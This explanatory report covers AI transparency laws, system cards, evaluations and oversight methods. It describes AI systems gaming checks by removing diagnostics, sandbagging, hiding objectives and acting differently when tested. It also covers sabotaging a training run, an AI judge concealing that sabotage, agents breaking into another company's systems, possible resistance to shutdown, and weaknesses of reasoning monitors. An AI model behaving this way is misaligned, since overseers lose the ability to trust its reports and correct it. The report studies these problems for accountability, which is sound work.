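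SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer chooses its own rules and is then legally required to follow them. If it commits in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before every release, it breaks the law by skipping the test, even though no statute mentions that test. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

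The weakness of this approach is that the company sets its own standard. A developer that promises little can easily keep its promises, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication counters this incentive, because researchers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks and point out what is missing.

The state laws also cover a narrow set of dangers. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A model that unfairly refuses thousands of loans is outside this definition, so a developer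 could comply fully without publishing anything useful to the shopkeeper.

### The frontier safety framework

SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework. The developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors and recognised standards, protects unreleased model weights (the numerical settings) from theft, and responds to critical safety incidents. The other topics are internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

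New York and Illinois copied the list almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only that the developer describe how it "approaches" them. A regulator could use the New York wording to reject a vague framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's wording.

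In the EU, developers give most of the detail about safety to the regulator. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety and security chapter write a framework and send it to the AI Office. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

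| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |
| Framework | Published, with redactions | Published "in detail", with redactions | Published, with redactions | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where necessary |
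| Document at release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Model report to the AI Office; summary published where necessary |
| Training data | Public documentation under a separate law | Not in the RAISE Act | Not in SB 315 | Public summary |
| Change to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days | Sent to the AI Office |

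From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a statement that names its contacts and main owners. New York's office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

A framework can cover all ten topics and still be weak, as the *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index. For the summer edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI (2.28, which the index gives as a C in its table and a C+ in its text) and Google DeepMind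 with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Only the four American leaders and xAI had published frameworks. The reviewers found that few of their thresholds were quantitative, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. For example, if a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to novices, two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether that has happened. Setting the threshold at doubling the novices' success rate would prevent that disagreement. The reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group and that nobody is identified in xAI's framework as having the authority to decide. SB 53's list of topics does not rule out either arrangement.

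The grades are less informative than these comparisons. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call the institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a small part of each grade measures agreement with the institute.

### From model cards to system cards

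The release document goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the data behind it, how its developers measured performance and where it should not be used. Their main innovation was to break the results down by group. For example, their card for a program that detects smiles in photographs listed separate error rates for men and women and for older and younger people. A card like this for the loan model would have shown the regulator at once whether the model treated recent movers differently.

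Frontier developers now mostly write system cards, which cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. These documents have also become much longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online catalogue, covers 28 cards that nine developers published between April 2025 and September 2026, and puts the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. The length reflects how many tests developers now run. Few people outside the field will read such a long document in full, a problem Ananny and Crawford anticipated when they warned that a company can bury revealing details.

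The three state laws call the release document a transparency report and accept a system card in its place. Every frontier developer must publish seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a safety result, so Developer C in the earlier example, which trained the largest of the three models but earns only $50 million, could comply without reporting any tests.

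Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their framework. Illinois requires these summaries in machine-readable form so that outsiders can check claims more easily. Software could then compare results on the same test across dozens of model cards.

Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's transparency reporting requirement starts. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, lists reporting as starting in January 2028, together with the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and the audits as starting then. The text of the act supports the second reading, because the reporting clause has no separate date and so would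 apply when the act takes effect in January 2027. The dispute matters little in practice, since any developer that releases a model nationwide will already have to produce a report under California law.

The duty to publish depends on deployment, which the laws define as making the model available to a third party. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it. Large developers still send the state confidential summaries of internal risks, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, whereas in New York the state's office has to agree to the schedule.

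### Testing one claim in a system card

A reader can test a safety claim by asking whether it identifies the model version, the threshold, the test, the result and who checked it. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it can give them substantial extra help. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

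Anthropic made clear that its claim was about Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. That condition is sensible because it shows what an attacker could get by stealing the model or defeating its filters, but it doesn't show how much help an ordinary user could get from the finished product.

Anthropic also named the threshold, CB-2, but described it only in words. If the model already gives significant help to well-resourced groups, a reader may well wonder how much more help would meet the threshold. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to levels of risk.

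The result is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic deserves credit for making that visible by publishing the unwelcome finding along with the reassuring one. But readers can't tell from the conclusion alone which test it rests on. To check it, they have to trace it back to particular experiments and work out what result would have led the company to a different conclusion. One direct experiment would be a human uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it without the model, and researchers compare the results. The index's reviewers, working from evidence collected up to June 3, found that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship models under review.

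The claim was Anthropic's judgment of its own model. SB 53 requires a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, but an outside firm can run one test without reviewing the developer's conclusion. One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

The company could make a stronger claim by reporting, to use invented numbers, that Mythos 5 with its safeguards off raised trained biologists' success rate at a stated task from 20% to 30%, against a company limit of 40%, and that a named laboratory had reviewed the design and the data. Anyone could then dispute the limit or the choice of task, or ask the laboratory what it saw.

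Even a precise score can mislead if it is published without the test conditions. The catalogue's entry for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires a model to learn unfamiliar games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that figure for a harness that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The same model scored 62.7% on the same day with the foundation's standard harness.

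### Training data and the Transparency Index

Companies disclose far less about their training data than about their tests. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content it used for training, whether or not it signed the code of practice. In the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they collected from them. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer copied its website, but not which articles the developer used.

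A California law separate from SB 53 has imposed a similar requirement since January 1, 2026. According to a legislative digest on CalMatters, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post documentation on their websites about the data used to train those systems. The law applies to systems released since January 2022.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic measure of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Each indicator has a written definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example, and a company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. To satisfy one of them, for instance, a company must disclose the five largest sources of each kind of data it acquired.

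| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | How the team got its information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team researched six |

IBM had the best score in 2025, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the worst, with 14. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect. Most published evaluations, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model can score well on questions it saw in training by recalling the answers.

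The average score fell from 58 to 40, but the two editions are not fully comparable. For 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for about half of the drop. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

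Some of the decline, however, reflects reduced disclosure rather than the new indicators. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Under the same new rules, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost only 2 and IBM and Writer improved. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it cares about transparency, since no outside pressure pushes all companies the same way. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

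DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models, yet they averaged only about 30 points.

Stanford CRFM lists no 2026 edition of the index, so the scores reflect what companies disclosed before SB 53 took effect. The state laws may not raise the scores much, because they require summaries of risk assessments, which most companies in the index already published in some form, and don't cover training compute, usage data or economic effects.

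### When companies change their commitments

All three state laws require a large frontier developer to review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need permission for the change, and the public may learn of it a month after it took effect. A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. In the EU, signatories of the code update their reports to the AI Office, at least every six months for their most capable models.

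The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

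The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would publicly announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind has similarly argued that safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

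This argument has some merit, because if one company pauses and loses its lead, the public may get a more dangerous model from another. But it is hard to hold a company to a promise that depends on its competitors, since one of them nearly always has weaker rules. When several companies adopt the same exception, each can point to the others to justify using it. The index's reviewers warned of a race to the bottom, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

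Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, their proposals would apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped together under verifiable terms. The proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also promised regular risk reports with some outside review, so the company committed itself to more disclosure while giving up a restraint on its conduct. A law based on disclosure gives little basis for objecting to that exchange. SB 53 may not even have required Anthropic to justify the change, because in December 2025 the company published a separate framework for complying with the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious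 promises in a document that the state does not enforce.

### Objections to publication

Companies worry most about trade secrets, because a detailed account of training or testing could save a competitor months of work. The state laws therefore let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers send the summaries of risks from internal use to the state confidentially, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests.

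These protections answer most of the objection, but they also let a company redact embarrassing material and call it a trade secret. Under SB 53, no official routinely checks the redactions. In Illinois, outside auditors will see the unredacted versions from 2028. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a commercial company can disclose a great deal and survive, although IBM has less to lose than a company whose whole value depends on having the best model.

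Publication could also help attackers. An account of how testers got past a model's filters would be useful to anyone who wants to do the same, and readers might learn something dangerous from the details of a biological test. A developer can usually publish the finding without the method. It can report how often testers defeated the filters and how severe the consequences were, while sharing the working attack only with the authorities. Outsiders cannot reproduce a test whose method they have never seen, so somebody with access has to check it for them.

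In the United States, companies can also object that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision (1985) gives the government more latitude to require businesses to publish factual and uncontroversial information about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. xAI sued over California's training-data law in December 2025, arguing that it compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation.

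A model's release date is a fact, but a company's assessment of whether its product could contribute to a catastrophe involves opinion, so the part of the frontier laws covering these assessments is more open to challenge. The laws' best defence is that each developer describes its own methods and conclusions, and the state does not dictate what it concludes.

Other critics think disclosure laws create paperwork without improving safety. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called the California bill burdensome and "untethered to measurable standards" in a statement reported by Kiowa County Press. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a related complaint about the first version of the RAISE Act. She wrote in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature then rewrote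 it to follow California's approach.

The two halves of Lekas's complaint conflict, since measurable standards would make the law more prescriptive. But he is right that a company can satisfy much of the law with general statements, as the seven basic items show. The Transparency Index offers some evidence that well-chosen questions get more informative answers. When its team sent companies a standard list of 100 questions in 2024, the companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each. The questions were specific, the answers went on a public scoreboard, and no company was legally obliged to reply. State regulators have stronger powers than the Stanford team had. New York's office could use its rule-making power to specify what "in detail" means, for example by requiring companies to give the model version, threshold, test, result and checker for every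 claim that a model is safe to release.

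## Gathering technical evidence of how a system behaves

A claim in a system card is only as credible as the tests and records behind it. Safety researchers developed many of the methods for producing this evidence, mostly to prevent failures rather than to help regulators question companies.

### Preventing failures and answering for them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early and widely cited list of safety problems. It covers accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. The paper gives five examples involving an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or cover up a mess to earn its reward. It might throw out someone's phone because asking about every stray object takes too long, put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying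 out new methods, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor. The paper explores technical remedies, such as penalising the robot for changing its surroundings more than it needs to.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists transparency and policy near its end, among related problems that also include privacy, fairness, security and abuse. Amodei and colleagues used "transparency" to mean understanding what a complicated system is doing, which engineers could achieve without telling the public anything.

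*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares this approach with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator who should have intervened was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber was in effect testing an unfinished product in public. Some errors were to be expected, so the safeguards around the car mattered more than the particular mistake. Better software might have saved her, but work on the software would not have revealed that managers were neglecting their own checks.

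*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which is about whether a model will behave well, from accountability, which is about what happens when it does not.

Accountability would still be necessary if a model were well aligned. The loan model could reduce defaults exactly as the bank intended and still treat recent movers unfairly, and somebody would have to judge whether the bank's conduct was acceptable. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index made a similar point about chatbots, saying that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably happened because alignment worked "too well", with models flattering vulnerable users or complying with malicious requests.

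When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported little misaligned behaviour in its tests. It still restricted access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, because the model's hacking skills could cause serious damage.

Accountability can't replace alignment, mainly because it often comes too late. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows the problem. A scientist tempted to do this would know it could end their career, but the agent has no career, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but only after the simulation has produced a misleading result.

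DeBardeleben mostly accepts the objection that autopilots have no careers either, and that society copes by holding companies responsible for them. He adds that the company's liability has to take some practical form before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions, a second approval for risky steps, or a way to undo them. He also uses "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does, for people whose own future depends on their decisions. In Bovens's broader sense, the threat of sanctions gives the company a reason to spend more on alignment.

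In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) consider whether software agents could take part in accountability themselves. They expect a rational agent to work harder on goals it must answer for, to avoid sanctions. Responding to this kind of proposal, DeBardeleben argues that an agent with a stake in its own survival might hide defects or resist being switched off. Most deployed systems have no such lasting preferences, so the dispute is theoretical for now.

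### Evaluations

To run an evaluation, a developer writes a set of tasks, gives them to the model and scores the results, often with another model as the grader. When testing for a dangerous capability, testers try hard to make the model succeed by giving it tools and repeated attempts, and they may use a version that has not been trained to refuse. One success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked. Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do, for example whether an agent that lacks permission stops to ask for it.

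Evaluations are good for comparing models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that the company's coding agent had worked on internally. In it, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Using real tasks makes the test more realistic, but the overview does not give the number of flags. A count of flags can also fall either because the model behaves better or because the monitor misses more misbehaviour.

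A model can also pass its tests and then cause harm as part of a larger product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies this as a crisis, and the language model writes a suitable response to a crisis. The employer then receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing each component separately would probably miss the problem, so Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine how the components affect one another. Testing the finished product would show that something had gone wrong, but it might not show which company should fix it.

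### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the bank wants to use an agent to answer customers' questions about their loans. It tests whether the agent ever reveals another customer's data, and finds no failures in 300 independent tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the agent has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing each test, and (1 − *p*)^300 of passing all of them. To find a 95% upper bound, the bank looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

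(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

The solution is just under 1%. Under a shortcut known as the rule of three, the upper bound after *n* tests without a failure is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1%. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The calculation shows only that, if the rate were above 1%, the bank would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But a 1% failure rate across 10 million conversations would mean 100,000 leaks.

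| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bank would need three times as many tests as conversations to get the bound down to one expected failure. A single failure in the original 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

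This calculation assumes that the grader notices every leak and that the bank uses the same version of the agent that it tested, with the same instructions and tools. It also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 tests were made by rewording 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would put the bound near 10%.

Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that most machine learning systems are only sure to perform well if the conditions of use match those of training. They called such a match difficult to check and "rare in practice". Similarly, if the bank tests its agent only with ordinary questions, it will learn almost nothing about whether a fraudster could get the agent to give in by repeatedly rephrasing a request.

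Raji and Dobbe describe a mismatch of this kind. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on treatment. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general for clinical practice, and when the project ended, no doctor trusted it enough to use it on real patients.

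### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, also threatens this assumption. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by asking models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models date from early 2025, and today's may well be better at this.

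Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose the bank's agent recognises 270 of the 300 tests and is especially careful in those. Only the other 30 then show how it normally behaves, so the upper bound on its leak rate rises from 1% to about 10%, which would allow a million leaks in 10 million conversations.

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training frontier models. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests, and that developers set thresholds that would block further progress. Tracking recognition is sensible, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so any count is likely to be too low. Developers could help readers by publishing the share of tests that the model appeared to recognise, along with its results on the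 rest.

### Looking inside the model

When a model processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these that correspond to concepts people understand. In the loan case, they could give the scoring model many pairs of applications that differ only in how long the applicant has lived at their address. They could then train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone which applicant had recently moved.

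If the probe succeeds, the model contains this information but may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researchers can alter the relevant pattern while leaving the application unchanged. If the score changes, they have evidence that the pattern affects the decision. The bank could learn much the same with less effort by rerunning the application with a different address. Interpretability is more useful when nobody knows which input to change, or when the model might behave differently in a test.

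In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this kind of investigation on a model they had trained to have a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the software that scores answers during training. Four teams who did not know this had to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using interpretability as well as experiments on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could send the model prompts but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. The successful teams had several tools, so their success cannot be attributed to interpretability alone. They also knew that there was a problem to find, which a regulator usually doesn't know.

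A probe detects only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that interpretability addresses "most" problems, not all, and that its focus on a model's internals leaves out the setting where people use the model. Researchers could understand every calculation in the scoring model and still miss that the bank had set the cut-off too high.

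### Reading the chain of thought

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use a monitor, usually another model, to read this text and flag anything suspicious. The reasoning can reveal an aim that the final answer does not. If the bank's agent writes in its reasoning that it will skip an identity check to save time, an investigator learns something that a transcript of a polite conversation would not show. OpenAI gave several outside testing organisations direct access to its models' reasoning. It says this allowed them to identify cases of scheming or of a model deliberately underperforming in a test.

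How far to trust a model's chain of thought is disputed. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. A chain of thought that shows no problem is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, though an incriminating passage is still good evidence of a problem. A reviewer for the Index went further and called chain-of-thought monitoring "untrustworthy", which seems too harsh for a method that has helped developers catch real misbehaviour.

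OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability depends partly on how developers train the model. If they reward reasoning for looking good, it may become less informative. For this reason, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought during training. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

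Competition could make the problem worse, because a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose out to one that doesn't. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy and extend a design technique OpenAI used in Astra, until humans could no longer follow models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

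InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of December 1, covers a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria focused on whether it can still monitor its models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this requirement. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

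### Logs that lead back to a person

A log records what a system did and when, but for accountability it also has to connect each action to a person or organisation. If a bank's AI agent changes a customer's repayment date, the log should record which version of the model acted, what information it had, whose credentials it used and who had approved that kind of change. An investigator can then trace the altered date back to the manager who let the agent make such changes without a second approval.

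Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions taken by OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems in July 2026. Nobody had directed each step, but DeBardeleben argues that human choices defined the episode, since OpenAI had told the agents to pursue advanced hacking and relied on containment that failed. Logs can also expose a gradual change that no single entry would reveal. For example, an agent may ask for slightly wider permissions each week, always for a plausible reason, until it can do far more than anyone intended.

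A log is poor evidence if the company under investigation can rewrite it. OpenAI's guidelines suggest keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which allows new entries but no edits. This protects existing entries, but the log will still lack anything the company didn't record. DeBardeleben observes that companies recording only final answers will learn much less from a failure than those recording the whole path from instruction to approval to action.

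Logs become harder to use when several agents work together. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. One of them wanted logs that would let developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step. Participants disagreed about who needs this detail, and some thought developers should see everything while users get a summary. The study suggests that even builders struggle to follow what their agents do, but it covers too few people, all from one company, to establish how common good logging is.

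One company's logs may also cover only part of the process, because, as Neumann and Singh point out, each company in the chain usually sees only the components it manages. The bank's log may show that it sent an application to the software firm and got back a score, while the steps that produced the score are recorded only in the firm's own logs. If both companies attached the same reference number to the application and agreed to keep their records for several years, a regulator could match them. The logs would contain a lot of personal data, so the companies would also have to restrict who can read them.

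### Combining the evidence in a safety case

None of these four kinds of evidence is enough by itself. A safety case combines them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did.

The bank might make the case that its customer agent will leak data in fewer than 1,000 of 10 million conversations. Its 300 tests support only a bound of 1%, or 100,000 leaks, so it adds two safeguards. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and stops suspicious replies, and a separate filter scans outgoing messages for account details. Suppose that, in trials with deliberately planted leaks, the monitor misses 10% and the filter 5%. If the two fail independently, the expected number of leaks is at most:

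10,000,000 × 1% × 10% × 5% = 500

The bank appears to have met its target, but this assumes that the filter and the monitor fail independently, which neither trial tested. They may have the same weakness, such as account numbers written out in words. If every leak that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the monitor adds nothing and the figure rises to 5,000. To test the assumption, the bank would have to run both safeguards together on the same planted leaks.

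An AI reviewer can share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it had the same objection. He recommends using reviewers that have different information and a different task from the agent, and a different design where possible.

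Laying out the argument this way helps accountability even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. When a leak happens, the regulator can ask which step failed and who approved it. The context also limits the claim, so the bank couldn't rely on the same case after giving the agent power to approve loans.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Two months earlier it had called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A developer that wants to release a model also has a conflict of interest, because it will look for evidence that supports release. Outside auditors who don't share that interest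 need to challenge its safety cases.

### "Detection is not prevention"

The reviewer who criticised interpretability gave another reason not to make it a company's main safety strategy: "detection is not prevention." The Future of Life Institute extends this objection to chain-of-thought monitoring in its summary, and advises Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as detection. The objection is right about harms that happen quickly or can't be undone. If a bank leaks a customer's data, even a perfect log of the leak can't make the data secret again. In the Uber case, the company had a way to detect inattentive operators, but managers seldom used it.

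A failure has to be detected before anyone can remedy it. Cranefield and Oren list four possible remedies: correcting the error, compensating the victim, sanctioning those responsible, and changing procedures so that the failure doesn't happen again. The prospect of detection can also prevent harm, because a company that expects a regulator to read its logs has a reason to fix problems early.

Detecting misbehavior early enough can prevent harm. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved, the monitor and other new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing. The tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor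 and tended to press ahead without asking the user's permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

In that case OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself. It could have released the model anyway, as long as doing so didn't break the law or its published commitments. Detecting a problem can help prevent harm only if someone with the power to stop the system sees the evidence in time.

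## Having developers' claims checked by outsiders

An outside audit is meant to stop a developer from being the only judge of its own evidence. Few frontier developers have had one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that most testers had no more access than an ordinary user. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts. Developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Testing by British and American government institutes still found safety problems before release, and the developers fixed them.

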